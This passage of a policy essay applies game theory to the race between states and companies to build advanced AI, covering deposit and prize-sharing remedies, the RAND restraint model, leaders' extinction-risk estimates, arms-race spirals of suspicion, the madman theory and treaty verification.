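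This result depends on the catastrophe being equally likely whoever deploys. Tan also considers a player who thinks his own system is safer. That player gets an extra benefit from going first, which Tan calls the saviour premium. It equals D times the difference between the two systems' chances of being safe. If he gives his own system a 0.5 chance of being safe and his rival's 0.45, the premium is 1,000 × 0.05 = 50. This exceeds the deployment cost of 10, so he would go first even if the prize were worthless. An indifferent player gets no premium and still needs a prize of 20, so in this version fear of catastrophe makes a leader more dangerous.

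Tan finds this reasoning in the AI industry. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has argued that his company must be at the frontier to influence the industry's safety standards, and Elon Musk presented his company xAI as a corrective to badly designed rivals. Conversely, under the same formula, a player who gave his rival's system a 0.55 chance of being safe would wait until the prize was worth 120, but leaders seldom think so well of their competitors. An omnicidal actor would have a reason to deploy first if his own system was the less safe one.

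### Two ways to change the payoffs

Tan's two proposed remedies both change what the players stand to gain or lose. Under private liability, a regulator would require each developer to deposit money before deployment, and would keep the deposit if the developer deployed without an independent safety certificate. Only the player who deploys can lose the deposit, so, unlike the catastrophe, it does not cancel out. Sabotage under MAIM would be a similar penalty because it targets only the side that rushes.

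In the example, a deposit of 1,000 would raise the threshold from 20 to 1,020. Tan asks for a deposit of 2,000 because the other player would also lose 1,000 in the catastrophe, and this would raise the threshold to 2,020. Developers have to pay in advance because after an extinction, as Tan puts it, "there will be no one alive to pay out". Tan concedes that nobody could deposit twice the cost of global ruin. A smaller deposit would still help, mainly against accidents that people survive, but a player who expected to dominate the world might accept losing the money. Another problem, if the players are governments, is who would hold the deposit.

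The other remedy is prize-sharing, in which a treaty guarantees the loser a share S of the winnings. This makes coming second less frightening, and the threshold becomes I/((1 − 2S)π). Promising the loser a quarter of the prize raises the threshold from 20 to only 40, and promising 40 per cent raises it to only 100. Raising it to 2,020 takes a share of about 49.5 per cent. The loser must also believe that the winner will share the prize, even though the winner may by then be strong enough to refuse.

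The two remedies have different effects on a leader who does not mind the catastrophe. The table shows how large the prize must be before each kind of player acts.

| | Fears the catastrophe (D = 1,000) | Indifferent to it (D = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear first strike | 1,020 | 20 |
| AI race | 20 | 20 |
| AI race with a deposit of 2,000 | 2,020 | 2,020 |
| AI race with equal shares | 2,040 | 40 |

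The deposit restrains both players, provided the indifferent one cares about money. If the players share the prize equally, neither gains by deploying first, so a fearful player deploys only when the prize justifies the risk of catastrophe. An indifferent player ignores that risk and deploys much sooner. Sharing the prize therefore lets fear restrain players again, but it also makes an indifferent player dangerous again. A fanatic might refuse to share because half a victory for his cause may be worth nothing to him.

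### When fear can slow a race

A model from the RAND Corporation gives more reason for hope. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries that each choose, without knowing the other's choice, either a baseline pace or an accelerated one that takes resources away from safety. The first country to develop AGI receives a payoff of A, and the other receives B. If only one accelerates, it will probably develop AGI first, and the slower country has probability x of doing so instead. If either accelerates, both face an expected loss of c from misaligned AI (AI with goals its developers did not intend), misuse or war.

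Mutual restraint is stable if

(0.5 − x)(A − B) < c

The left side is what a country gains by accelerating while its rival holds back. Suppose the winner gets 100, the loser gets nothing and the slower country has a 0.2 chance of winning. Accelerating alone then raises a country's chance from 0.5 to 0.8, which is worth 30. If the expected harm from accelerating is 50, a player who counts all of it has a reason to hold back, but a player who counts only half of it does not, because 25 is less than 30. The table shows the payoffs as each player sees his own.

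| | Counts the whole cost (50) | Counts half of it (25) |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 50 | 50 |
| Accelerates alone | 30 | 55 |
| Holds back while the rival accelerates | −30 | −5 |
| Both accelerate | 0 | 25 |

The careful player holds back if he expects his rival to do so, since 50 is better than 30. The other player accelerates whatever he expects his rival to do, because 55 is better than 50 and 25 is better than −5. The careful player can foresee this and will accelerate too, to get 0 instead of −30. One player who discounts the danger is therefore enough to start a race, and a small chance of facing such a player may have a similar effect.

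The tipping point in this example is 60 per cent, since 30 is 60 per cent of 50. A leader can fall below it without being a fanatic. He may be optimistic about his engineers, or psychic numbing may make an enormous disaster seem only somewhat worse than a large one. He still values mutual restraint at 50 and a race at only 25, so an agreement with reliable enforcement could appeal to him. A completely indifferent leader values both outcomes at 50, so he would gain nothing from an agreement.

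Two careful players may also end up racing. If each expects the other to accelerate, both accelerate, and neither can do better by changing course alone. Abraham and colleagues therefore think that countries need to share information and verify each other's commitments, even when they would all prefer to cooperate.

They also extend the model over many rounds, in any of which AGI might arrive. Countries earn something from ordinary AI progress in the meantime, and if p is the chance that a round passes without AGI, restraint is stable when

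((1 − p)/p) × ((0.5 − x)(A − B) − c) < C − F

The careful player becomes easier to restrain as AGI gets closer. When AGI is unlikely to arrive soon, with p at 0.9, he holds back unless accelerating alone would earn him more than about 2.2 extra per round compared with mutual restraint. When p is 0.5, it would have to earn him more than 20 extra. The player who counts half the cost becomes harder to restrain. For him to hold back, mutual restraint must earn him about 0.6 more per round than accelerating alone when p is 0.9, and 5 more when p is 0.5. An agreement that both find tolerable in the early years could therefore break down near the end.

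Holding back seems unlikely to earn more before AGI arrives, since faster developers presumably attract more customers and investors. Abraham and colleagues show that countries can sustain restraint by threatening to accelerate permanently if the other side cheats. The threat works best when AGI is far off and both sides value the years of cooperation they would lose.

### Which model fits the present

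The models agree more than they seem to. In the last table, once the rival has decided to accelerate, accelerating in return is better by 30 for both the careful player (0 against −30) and the careless one (25 against −5). How bad a catastrophe would be no longer affects the choice, just as in Tan's model. Fear makes a difference only while the rival might still hold back. Tan gives a similar explanation for the contrast, saying that Abraham and colleagues describe the choice before a race begins, whereas in a race already under way the opponent's acceleration is the default.

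They also differ on how dangerous the slower path is. For Abraham and colleagues, only acceleration brings catastrophic harm. In Tan's model, any deployment carries some risk until safety research is complete, and a player who waits cannot reduce the risk from a rival's system.

Tan argues that the race has begun, noting that AI development in the United States and China sped up in 2024 and 2025 while researchers were warning about extinction. OpenAI also disbanded a prominent safety team in 2024. But companies whose leaders did not believe the warnings would also speed up, for ordinary commercial reasons, so this evidence does not show that the cancellation effect caused the acceleration.

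Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing to superintelligence. They see neither the secrecy nor the tight technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and they think American companies and officials have largely created the story of a race. The United States has loosened some export controls to let Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which it would be unlikely to do if it were sure it was in a race for survival.

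The RAND model seems to fit relations between the two governments better at present, because each can still influence what the other does. Tan's model better fits the final stage of the race, when one side may become convinced that the other is about to deploy. It may already describe competition between companies, which have fewer ways to make binding promises to one another. Tan predicts that a limited AI disaster, or "warning shot", would not slow the race unless it led governments to change the payoffs. But if the race was still avoidable, a shared fright might help each government believe that the other would hold back.

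The RAND model also has a weakness, because it assumes that both countries see the same dangers. Donald Trump has proclaimed that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and Rendall and colleagues think his administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would be aligned with human intentions. Xi Jinping has mentioned loss of control in a speech, but outsiders cannot easily tell how much weight he gives it. The two leaders may well take different fractions of the harm into account. Both models also assume only two players, equal to each other. Tan argues that adding more would not change the result, since the catastrophe cancels out between any pair of them. Abraham and colleagues think more players would make restraint harder, because any one of them could impose the harm on all the rest.

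### How much risk people have accepted

During the Manhattan Project, some physicists worried that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere or the oceans. Arthur Compton, who led one of the project's laboratories, later told the writer Pearl S. Buck that he would have stopped the work if the chance of destroying the Earth had been more than about three in a million. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes Buck's 1959 article, in which Compton said it would be "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity. The calculated chance was supposedly slightly below his limit.

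The story is weak evidence of how the project decided. Buck published it fourteen years after the first atomic test. Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, denied that there had ever been such a probability, saying the reaction was impossible. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* says the estimate "allegedly" met the limit, and adds that nobody could be sure the figures were right until the first bomb went off. But the story shows how much risk Compton, looking back, thought a responsible person should accept, even with Nazi Germany as the rival. Hitler apparently disliked the risk too. Speer recalled that he was "plainly not delighted" by the thought of the Earth turning into a glowing star under his rule.

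The Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" expressed the opposite view, that losing to communism would be worse than nuclear war. Hendrycks and colleagues, quoted by Rendall and colleagues, warn that similar reasoning could lead officials to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI. Their warning is a prediction, and people who repeated the slogan were not necessarily ready to die. But a leader who believed the slogan would see defeat as a heavy loss and so have more reason to race than either model assumes.

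Several people who build AI have given double-digit estimates of the risk. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10 per cent (Shendruk, 2026, *Stop trusting the extinction math*). That is over 30,000 times Compton's limit. *We're all going to die?* (Gunitsky, 2026) lists other figures that circulated at the time: 10 to 20 per cent from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, 20 per cent from Musk and 10 to 25 per cent from Amodei. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that the AI researcher Paul Christiano gave no number but saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon.

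These figures express only how confident each person feels, because, as the political scientist Gunitsky points out, there are no past cases from which to calculate them. Shendruk objects that the numbers make a claim without data behind it look scientific. Both are right that the figures are poor forecasts, but they are better evidence about the people who give them. Someone who believes there is a 10 per cent chance of extinction and keeps building AI has shown that he will tolerate that risk.

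He may not mean it, and some critics suspect that such warnings are a form of advertising. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic that September after three years of research there and at OpenAI, wrote in a post that the fear is sincere and that many executives tone it down in public (reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?*, 2026). This is one person's testimony, but it fits the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, which ranks the danger alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed it.

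Their estimates weaken the claim that competition leaves no choice. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 blog post by a philosophy teacher, calculates that mutual restraint is stable when the chance of catastrophe is above W/(W + D), where W is the value of winning and D is the harm from catastrophe. For someone who thinks catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 10 per cent. At 99 times as bad, it falls to 1 per cent. On these assumptions, several AI leaders already believe the risk is high enough for an agreement to hold, provided each side trusts the other to keep it.

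For someone who does not mind the catastrophe, D is 0 and the required chance of catastrophe is 100 per cent, so no realistic warning would persuade him. A commenter on the post added that an ordinary leader may be closer to this position than he appears, because he might hope that superintelligence would save him from ageing and death. Winning would then be worth far more to him than to his country.

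### Great powers and threats to everyone

The political scientist Nathan Sears studied why states so often fail to act against dangers to all of humanity. He called the modern condition "survival interdependence". Gunitsky, who was on his dissertation committee, explains that each state's survival depends more and more on what other states do, whether or not states recognise this. The cancellation effect is an extreme case, because a country can hold back and still be destroyed by its rival's mistake.

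According to the abstract reproduced in *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, a memorial on the Effective Altruism Forum, Sears found that states have repeatedly failed to take extraordinary action for humanity's survival. The outcome depended mainly on whether the great powers agreed or were rivals, because no world authority can act for humanity. A well-known example is the failure of the American proposals of 1946 to put atomic energy under international control. The United States and the Soviet Union both had reason to fear a nuclear war, but neither trusted the other enough to accept its terms.

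This supports the RAND model's claim that fear makes cooperation possible without guaranteeing it. It also suggests that greater alarm about AI may achieve little while the United States and China remain hostile. Sears thought treating such threats as national security issues could make them worse, presumably because each government then concentrates on protecting itself from the other. But Abraham and colleagues cite nuclear arms control and the Biological Weapons Convention as cases in which adversaries recognised a common danger and agreed to limits.

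### Why racing may not serve a state's own interests

Many advocates of racing grant that AGI is dangerous but think that losing would be worse. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) reply that even a purely selfish state should not race. They accept for the sake of argument that AGI may arrive soon and could let its owner dominate everyone else.

Racing exposes the winner as well as the loser to five dangers: preventive war could break out, control of AI could be lost suddenly, it could be lost gradually, somebody in the winning country could use an obedient AI to seize power, or rapid disruptions could add up to a general collapse. These dangers rest on different assumptions, so a sceptic who dismisses one still has to deal with the others. If each had only a 5 per cent chance, and they were independent, the chance of at least one would be about 23 per cent.

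Winning the race may also be worth less than advocates expect. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who doubts that superintelligence could disarm a nuclear rival, and other analysts who expect espionage to erase any lead. If they are right, the prize in both models is smaller and much less exclusive, which weakens the case for racing.

Katzke and Futerman (2025) think the argument for racing undermines itself. If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and states care above all about survival, then the rival has a strong reason to attack before the leader finishes building it. They call this a trust dilemma, in which both sides would cooperate if each could rely on the other.

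Racing can also prompt a rival to race when it otherwise might not have. China, for example, may start racing if it concludes that the United States already is. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum concede that racing may be justified against an opponent who is certain to race, which is the situation Tan describes. But they argue that such certainty is implausible and that a state's own behaviour affects what its opponent does.

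The best counterargument is that a lead can make AI development safer. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that the United States should stay well ahead so that it could slow down at the critical moment and use the time for safety work. More capable AI also gives safety researchers more realistic systems to study and may do some of the research itself. But a lead helps only if the government is willing to give up some of it by slowing down, and in a close race there is little room to do so. Rendall and colleagues add that the plan assumes China would neither attack first nor refuse the terms the United States offered afterwards.

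They see more promise in sharing safety research, because no state gains from its rival losing control of superintelligence. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, devices that hinder unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Similar sharing could work even between countries that cannot agree on a pause.

A leader who does not mind catastrophe has less reason to care about safety, but he still wants an AI that obeys him. In Tan's model, he wins the prize only if the system is safe. If the prize is worth 1,000, raising the chance of safety from 0.5 to 0.6 is worth 100 to him, compared with 200 to a player who also counts catastrophe as a loss of 1,000. A fanatical government might therefore adopt safety methods that other countries offered it, but those methods would also make its AI more useful to its cause. An omnicidal actor who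 wanted the catastrophe would have no reason to adopt them.

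## How a small chance of facing such an actor undoes cooperation

The race models above mostly assume that players know each other's preferences, but governments seldom have that knowledge. They see a rival's speeches, budgets and laboratories, and have to guess whether its leader would keep an agreement or go ahead regardless of what others did. Leaders who would always go ahead may be rare, but the fear of facing one can be enough to wreck an agreement that almost everyone would have kept.

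In *Arms Races and Negotiations*, Baliga and Sjöström (2004) proved this for a simple arms race. They started from Schelling's story of a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would be happy for the burglar to leave quietly, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to shoot.

### A race that almost nobody wants

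Two players simultaneously decide whether to build new weapons. If neither builds, both get 0. Building costs c. If only one player builds, that player gains μ, the value of having the stronger arsenal, and the other loses d, the harm from having the weaker one. The table shows each player's payoff.

| | Rival builds | Rival holds back |
|---|---|---|
| He builds | −c | μ − c |
| He holds back | −d | 0 |

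Both players know d and μ, but each knows only his own c. c includes more than money. A leader who enjoys the prestige of new weapons, or who cares little about what else the money could buy, has a low c. Baliga and Sjöström assume that c is always smaller than d, so every player would rather build than be the only one without the weapons.

When d is 100 and μ is 1, a player with a c of 30 gets 0 if both hold back and −29 if he builds alone, so he doesn't want to start a race. But if he expects his rival to build, he will build too, because that gives him −30 instead of −100. A player whose c is below 1 gains by building even when he is sure that his rival won't. He always builds, whether he is a fanatic who wants the weapons for his cause or a politician whose voters work in the arms factories.

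If p is the chance that the rival builds, an ordinary player builds when

c < (1 − p)μ + pd

For the player with a c of 30, this happens when p is above about 29 per cent, which is his tolerance. A player with a c of 10 has a tolerance of about 9 per cent.

### How the doubt spreads

Suppose that 2 per cent of players always build, and that the tolerances of the rest are spread evenly between 0 and 50 per cent. Nobody can tell the types apart, so each player starts by expecting a 2 per cent chance that his rival will build. Ordinary players with tolerances below 2 per cent therefore build too, which raises the expected share of builders to 6 per cent. Everyone can work this out, so players with tolerances below 6 per cent also build, and the share rises to 14 per cent. By the same reasoning it rises to 29 per cent and then to 58 per cent. Since nobody has a tolerance above 50 per cent, everyone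 then builds.

The chain continues only if each step alarms more players. If no ordinary player has a tolerance below 20 per cent, a 2 per cent chance alarms nobody and the share stays at 2 per cent. Raising the average tolerance isn't enough to stop the chain. If tolerances were spread evenly from 0 to 100 per cent, twice as high as before, the share would rise slowly through 4, 6 and 8 per cent and still end at 100.

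Baliga and Sjöström's general version, which they call the multiplier condition, is

F(c)d ≥ c for every possible c

where F(c) is the share of players whose cost is c or less. When μ is small, c/d is roughly a player's tolerance. The condition therefore means that, for any percentage, at least that percentage of players would build if they saw that big a chance of their rival building. If it holds, everybody builds, however rare the players who always do. If it fails and μ is small enough, restraint becomes possible. It still isn't guaranteed, because players who all expect one another to build will do so.

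Every player in this model reasons correctly, whereas the political scientist Robert Jervis had suggested that irrationality drives such spirals. Real leaders may not reason through five rounds of what others will think, and if they stopped after two, only 14 per cent of players would be building. But governments can often see a nervous neighbour arming and don't need to deduce it. Baliga and Sjöström cite the common argument that mutual distrust drove Britain and Germany's arms race before the First World War.

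The chain also depends on neither player being sure what kind of player the other is. If everyone could see that one of them was an ordinary player with a tolerance above 2 per cent, that player could hold back, and so could any ordinary rival. A government can therefore help by making its own intentions obvious, even if it learns nothing about the other side's.

### What talk can do

Cheap talk means messages that bind nobody and have no direct effect on the players' payoffs. An arms treaty counts as cheap talk if no court can enforce it. Such talk might seem useless, since every player wants his rival to hold back and so benefits from sounding peaceful. Baliga and Sjöström show that simple honesty fails, because if the players more inclined to build weapons said "Hawk" and the others said "Dove", an arms race would be certain.

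A stranger arrangement, in which the most dangerous and the most peaceful players send the same message, works. The percentages below come from applying Baliga and Sjöström's equations to the example in which 2 per cent of players always build.

| Group | Share of players | Tolerance | Message | What he does next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very tough | 8% | Below 3%, or always builds | Dove | Builds |
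| Fairly tough | 18% | 3% to 12% | Hawk | Holds back only if his rival also said Hawk |
| Normal | 74% | Above 12% | Dove | Holds back only if his rival also said Dove |

Very tough players say Dove because they want to catch a normal player unarmed. Normal players say Dove because they want peace and will accept a small risk of betrayal. Fairly tough players dislike that risk more, so they say Hawk. Saying Hawk starts more arms races, but it lets them know what the rival will do. Two players who both say Hawk can trust each other, because a player who always builds would have said Dove.

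When two players both say Dove, each knows that the other is not in the fairly tough group. The chance that the other will build is then about 10 per cent, which every normal player can tolerate. Ruling out the fairly tough players leaves a gap in the range of tolerances, which stops the chain.

In this example, letting the players talk raises the share of cases in which both hold back from zero to about 58 per cent. In another 12 per cent of cases, a very tough player builds against a normal one who trusted him. Baliga and Sjöström prove that any arrangement of this kind must allow some betrayal, because a player who always builds will not reveal his intention. The results are better when such players are rarer.

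| Share who always build | Chance that both hold back after talking |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 88% |
| 0.5% | 76% |
| 2% | 58% |
| 4% | This arrangement breaks down |

The limit in this example is about 3.7 per cent. Talk can also fail when dangerous players are rare, because players may ignore the messages. Talk does not help if the problem is a faulty warning system, since a false alarm does not depend on what the rival wants. It also does not help if striking first brings a large advantage, because most players would then want to strike regardless of what they heard.

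The history is mixed too. In 1912 Britain asked Germany about limiting warships, and Churchill proposed a "naval holiday" for 1913, but Germany resisted and the naval race continued. In 1935 Hitler seemed more accommodating and agreed to limit the German fleet to 35 per cent of the size of Britain's, but he later repudiated the agreement. Baliga and Sjöström count him as an insincere dove. They suggest that both sides in the Cold War may have been sincere about the 1963 treaty restricting nuclear tests.

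### An AI slowdown

Baliga and Sjöström's model fits a proposed AI slowdown fairly well, though they did not apply it to AI. In such a slowdown, two governments agree to slow their most advanced AI projects, and each then privately decides whether to keep the promise. Here d is the harm from slowing down while the rival pulls ahead, μ is the gain from pulling ahead alone, and c is what a government loses by carrying on at full speed, including whatever weight its leader gives to losing control of the AI.

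A fanatic who wants superintelligence for his cause would always keep pursuing it. So would a leader who thinks the dangers are exaggerated, like the player in the RAND model who counted only half the harm. Such leaders are probably much more common than one in fifty, so the 2 per cent in the example may be too low.

The weakest part of the application is its assumption that μ is small. If most governments think the first superintelligence would bring them world dominance, most will want to break the agreement, and reassurance about the rival won't change that. The payoffs would have to change, for example through penalties. If the gain from cheating looks modest, or most leaders take the danger seriously, mutual suspicion becomes the main obstacle.

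In that case the agreement has to reassure the most nervous government, because the chain starts with that government. It might be enough to convince each side that it could catch up within months if the other cheated, since this reduces d. Inspections can help by showing that the rival has slowed down.

Cooperation becomes harder with more countries. If a government has twelve rivals and each has a 2 per cent chance of carrying on regardless, the chance that at least one does is about 22 per cent. That would be too high even for a government willing to tolerate a 20 per cent chance. This is a rough extension of the original model, which has only two players.

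### When fear of a reckless rival wins concessions

Suspicion can also make people back down. In the game of chicken, where two drivers head for each other and the one who swerves loses, a driver who thinks the other is drunk has good reason to swerve. In *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict*, Baliga and Sjöström (2019) show that a territorial dispute resembles chicken when fighting would be very damaging and a player can avoid it by giving way. It resembles the arms race when fighting would be less damaging and moving first brings a significant advantage. They add that if players feared a surprise attack, the dispute could resemble the arms race even when war would be very damaging.

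A leader who thinks he is playing chicken may therefore want to look reckless. Daniel Ellsberg, then a nuclear strategist, explained why in a 1959 lecture that McManus (2019) discusses in *Revisiting the Madman Theory*. A threat to start a ruinous war is hard to believe because carrying it out would ruin the leader who made it. It becomes easier to believe if he seems not to mind being ruined, or is so unpredictable that any given act has at least a 1 per cent chance of happening. Ellsberg told McManus that he had meant this as a warning about America's adversaries, not as advice.

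Richard Nixon had been vice president under Eisenhower, who believed that nuclear threats had helped end the Korean War. In 1968 Nixon told his adviser H. R. Haldeman about his "Madman Theory", which was to make the North Vietnamese believe that he "might do anything to stop the war".

### Nixon's nuclear alert

In 1969 Nixon secretly warned North Vietnam that he would take drastic measures unless the war was settled by 1 November. His staff had a plan to bomb the country and mine its main harbour. According to the National Security Archive (2023), the strength of the American antiwar movement forced him to drop the plan. Instead, he put American nuclear forces around the world on alert from 13 to 30 October, hoping to frighten the Soviet Union into pressing North Vietnam for concessions.

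The alert had to scare the Soviet government without American voters or allies finding out, because Nixon knew both would object. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Increased Readiness Posture* (1969) ordered the bomber force to take actions that the Soviets could detect but that "should not be threatening". A week into the alert, Pentagon officials were still asking whether the Soviets had noticed, according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*.

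Soviet policymakers noticed changes in American forces during the alert but had no idea what they were for, according to later interviews cited in Seitz and Talmadge's *The Predictable Hazards of Unpredictability* (2020). *Why Trump's Madman Act Doesn't Work* (2025), by the same two scholars, mentions some evidence that the Soviets took the alert as a warning about their border conflict with China. The Soviets did not change their position on Vietnam. The alert also forced American crews to relax some safety rules, and a B-52 carrying nuclear weapons came close to an accident.

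Even Nixon's purpose is not quite certain. The Federation of American Scientists' *Purpose of 1969 Nuclear Alert Remains a Mystery* reports that State Department historians with full access to the classified record could not definitively explain it. Soviet officials had little chance of working it out in two weeks if American historians could not do so decades later.

### Does a reputation for madness help?

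Khrushchev tried something similar over Berlin in 1958, when he gave the Western powers six months to negotiate a peace treaty with East Germany and threatened war if they refused his terms. He also made drunken threats of nuclear war at dinner. The British foreign secretary thought him capable of anything, but Nixon, who met him in Moscow, decided the threats were mostly for show. In 1961 Kennedy told him that a nuclear exchange would kill 70 million people in ten minutes, and recalled that Khrushchev "just looked at me as if to say, 'So what?'" Khrushchev dropped the demand and walled off West Berlin without starting a war.

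Hitler did better in 1938. British officials privately called him half mad, but they believed, or hoped, that he was extreme only about uniting Germans in one state. They let him take the German-speaking part of Czechoslovakia because they expected that to satisfy him. McManus argues that a reputation for extremism is most useful when it covers a single issue, because the other side can then give way without expecting endless further demands.

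A leader who seems extreme about everything cannot reassure opponents that complying will keep them safe. McManus thinks American officials saw Muammar Qaddafi of Libya and Saddam Hussein of Iraq as such leaders, and the United States bombed Libya in 1986 and invaded Iraq in 2003. The United States was far stronger than either country, so it was able to attack, and it might have done so even without that perception. But both cases fit Schelling's rule that a threat works only on people who expect to be spared if they comply. Baliga points out in Kellogg Insight's *Is an Unpredictable Leader Good for National Security?* (2017) that a "madman" who meets this condition is "no longer mad", because he has to be accommodating when obeyed as well as dangerous when refused.

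*Crazy Like a Fox?* (McManus, 2020), a larger study, supports the same conclusion. It compared more than 62,000 yearly pairings of leaders to see who started military disputes with whom. Leaders with a strong reputation for madness were more likely to be challenged, even after accounting for factors such as military strength and recent disputes. When such a leader started a dispute, the other side was more likely to fight back. A slight reputation for madness did seem to help in a crisis if the leader's country was militarily weak. McManus concludes that the effect of a reputation for madness is "more often harmful than helpful".

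*Crazy like a Fox?* uses news reports to measure madness, and journalists may call a leader mad because he is already heading for a fight. McManus used the previous year's reputation to reduce this problem, but this probably doesn't remove it. The finding about fighting back also rests on few cases, because strongly "mad" leaders started only about 14 of the 759 disputes.

*Madman or Mad Genius?* (Schwartz 2023) is more favorable to the madman strategy. In five survey experiments, perceived madness gave a leader limited advantages in bargaining with foreign adversaries but significantly reduced his support at home. Survey respondents may not react as foreign ministers would, but the result fits Nixon's experience, since he had to hide his nuclear alert from his own public.

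In the Washington Examiner's *Trump walks a fine line between madness and the madman theory* (2026), the historian James Boys credits Donald Trump's madman approach with new trade deals and higher defence spending by NATO allies. Seitz and Talmadge accept that Trump has won concessions but attribute them mainly to American economic strength. Boys also worries that an opponent might believe a threat and strike first.

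Most of this evidence concerns threats made to win a particular dispute. Feigned recklessness would do more damage to an AI slowdown, where each side needs to believe that the other will hold back. In the earlier example, if a leader's pretence doubled the suspected share of players who always build, from 2 to 4 per cent, talk would no longer work. His rivals would speed up, and he would have to race against them even if he had only wanted a better deal.

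### The cost of suspecting the wrong person

A government can also make the opposite mistake, treating a cautious rival as a fanatic and giving up cooperation needlessly. Iraq is a partial example. Saddam had invaded two of his neighbours, so fear of him was reasonable, but after the 2003 invasion inspectors found none of the stockpiles of banned weapons that the American government had gone to war over. Ronald Reagan came close to this mistake with the Soviet Union, whose leaders he described in 1983 as ready to commit any crime. He later reached successful arms control agreements with them, once he was convinced that they would not take advantage of the United States. The long argument over Iran's rulers is partly about which of the two mistakes is worse.

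The payoffs from the arms race can be used to compare misplaced trust with misplaced suspicion. If the player with a c of 30 trusts a rival who then builds, he gets −100 instead of −30, so he loses 70. If he builds against a rival who would have held back, he gets −29 instead of 0, so he loses 29, less than half as much. But if only 2 per cent of rivals are dangerous, he loses an average of 0.02 × 70 = 1.4 through misplaced trust and 0.98 × 29 = 28.4 through misplaced suspicion. Trusting his rival is therefore much the better choice, provided that ordinary rivals do hold back, and the chain of doubt is so damaging because it removes that assurance.

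Enormous stakes don't justify suspicion by themselves, because racing towards superintelligence could be catastrophic too. Domination by a fanatic with superintelligence might be far worse than a loss of 100. If it were a loss of 10,000 and the loss from racing, c, were still only 30, the player's tolerance would fall to about 0.3 per cent, and a 2 per cent chance of facing a fanatic would be more than enough reason to race. But if racing brought a 10 per cent chance of an equally terrible catastrophe, c would be 1,000 and the tolerance would be back at about 10 per cent.

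Misplaced suspicion is sometimes easier to correct than misplaced trust, as Reagan's case suggests, because a government that wrongly trusted a rival with superintelligence might not get a second chance. But suspicion tends to be self-confirming, because when it provokes a cautious rival into racing, that rival looks just like the fanatic the other side feared.

### Telling indifference from talk

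Evidence about whether a leader is indifferent to mass death is useful only if indifferent and cautious leaders would behave differently. Speeches are poor evidence because both kinds of leader have reasons to make them. Suppose 80 per cent of indifferent leaders talk casually about mass death, and 20 per cent of cautious ones do the same in the hope of gaining something. Hearing such a speech should raise the chance that a leader is indifferent from 2 per cent to about 7.5 per cent. He is still very probably bluffing, but a 7.5 per cent chance would be more than enough to worry a nervous neighbour.

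Actions with serious consequences are more informative than words. If half of indifferent leaders but only 1 per cent of cautious ones would take a certain action, seeing a leader take it raises the chance that the leader is indifferent from 2 per cent to about 51 per cent. Pressing on with an attack when a nuclear power is visibly about to retaliate might be such an action. Outsiders could learn more from Mao's care not to fire on American ships than from his speech in Moscow. Hitler's occupation of Prague in March 1939 was evidence of greater danger, because a wish to unite Germans could not explain it.

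Peaceful conduct is evidence of good faith only if it requires some sacrifice. Hitler's naval agreement of 1935 was weak evidence because his fleet was so far below the limit that it barely constrained him for years. Endorsing a statement about AI safety similarly requires little sacrifice. Holding back a finished system while a competitor catches up requires a large one, and a leader who meant to race whatever happened would be reluctant to do it. A patient fanatic might still do so if he expected to gain more by cheating later.

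Succession plans can show whether a leader cares what happens after him. The Kim family has ruled North Korea for three generations, and a ruler who prepares his child to take over presumably wants there to be a country left to rule. This is good evidence that he doesn't want everyone dead, but much weaker evidence that he isn't a fanatic, since a fanatic also wants his cause to outlive him. Hitler named a successor the day before he killed himself, and wanted him to continue the war. Iran's preparations to keep fighting after its leaders were dead are also ambiguous, because they suit both a regime that wants to survive and one that welcomes martyrdom.

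These signs all require some guesswork about motives. Zeitzoff (2026), in *It's a Mad World*, points out that leaders care about status, grievances and their legacy as well as money and power, and that scholars find the first three harder to quantify. It may be easier to find out who could stop a leader than what he wants.

Allies can sometimes restrain a leader. In 1950, after Truman said publicly that he had not ruled out using nuclear weapons in Korea, the British prime minister flew to Washington uninvited and obtained a promise that Truman would consult him first. Nixon had to consider a sceptical defence secretary as well as demonstrators. To judge the danger, a rival can ask whether a leader needs anyone's agreement before he acts, whether those people expect to go on living in the country afterwards, and what happened to the last official who refused an order. Even a leader who is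 only a gambler is more dangerous than his speeches alone would suggest if he has replaced all such people with loyalists.

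## Verification when the violator does not fear punishment

A government that cannot tell what a rival leader wants can still inspect what his engineers are doing. Inspections usually work because violators fear getting caught, but that fear does little to deter a leader who doesn't care what happens to him or his country afterwards. Inspections can still help against him, but only if they reveal a violation early enough for other governments to stop him.

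### Deterring a cheat and stopping one

An ordinary party keeps an agreement if

chance of detection × penalty > gain from cheating

Suppose that a government would gain 100 by cheating and lose 200 if penalised, and that inspectors visit once a year with a 90 per cent chance of finding any violation since their last visit. The expected penalty is 0.9 × 200 = 180, which is well above the gain, so the government has a strong reason to comply. Even a 51 per cent chance of detection would be enough. Finding the violation months after it happens hardly weakens deterrence, as long as other governments can still impose the penalty.

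Now suppose a leader counts the same penalty as a loss of only 20. Even certain detection would not deter him. Other governments have to stop him physically, and they can do so only if

detection time + response time < breakout time

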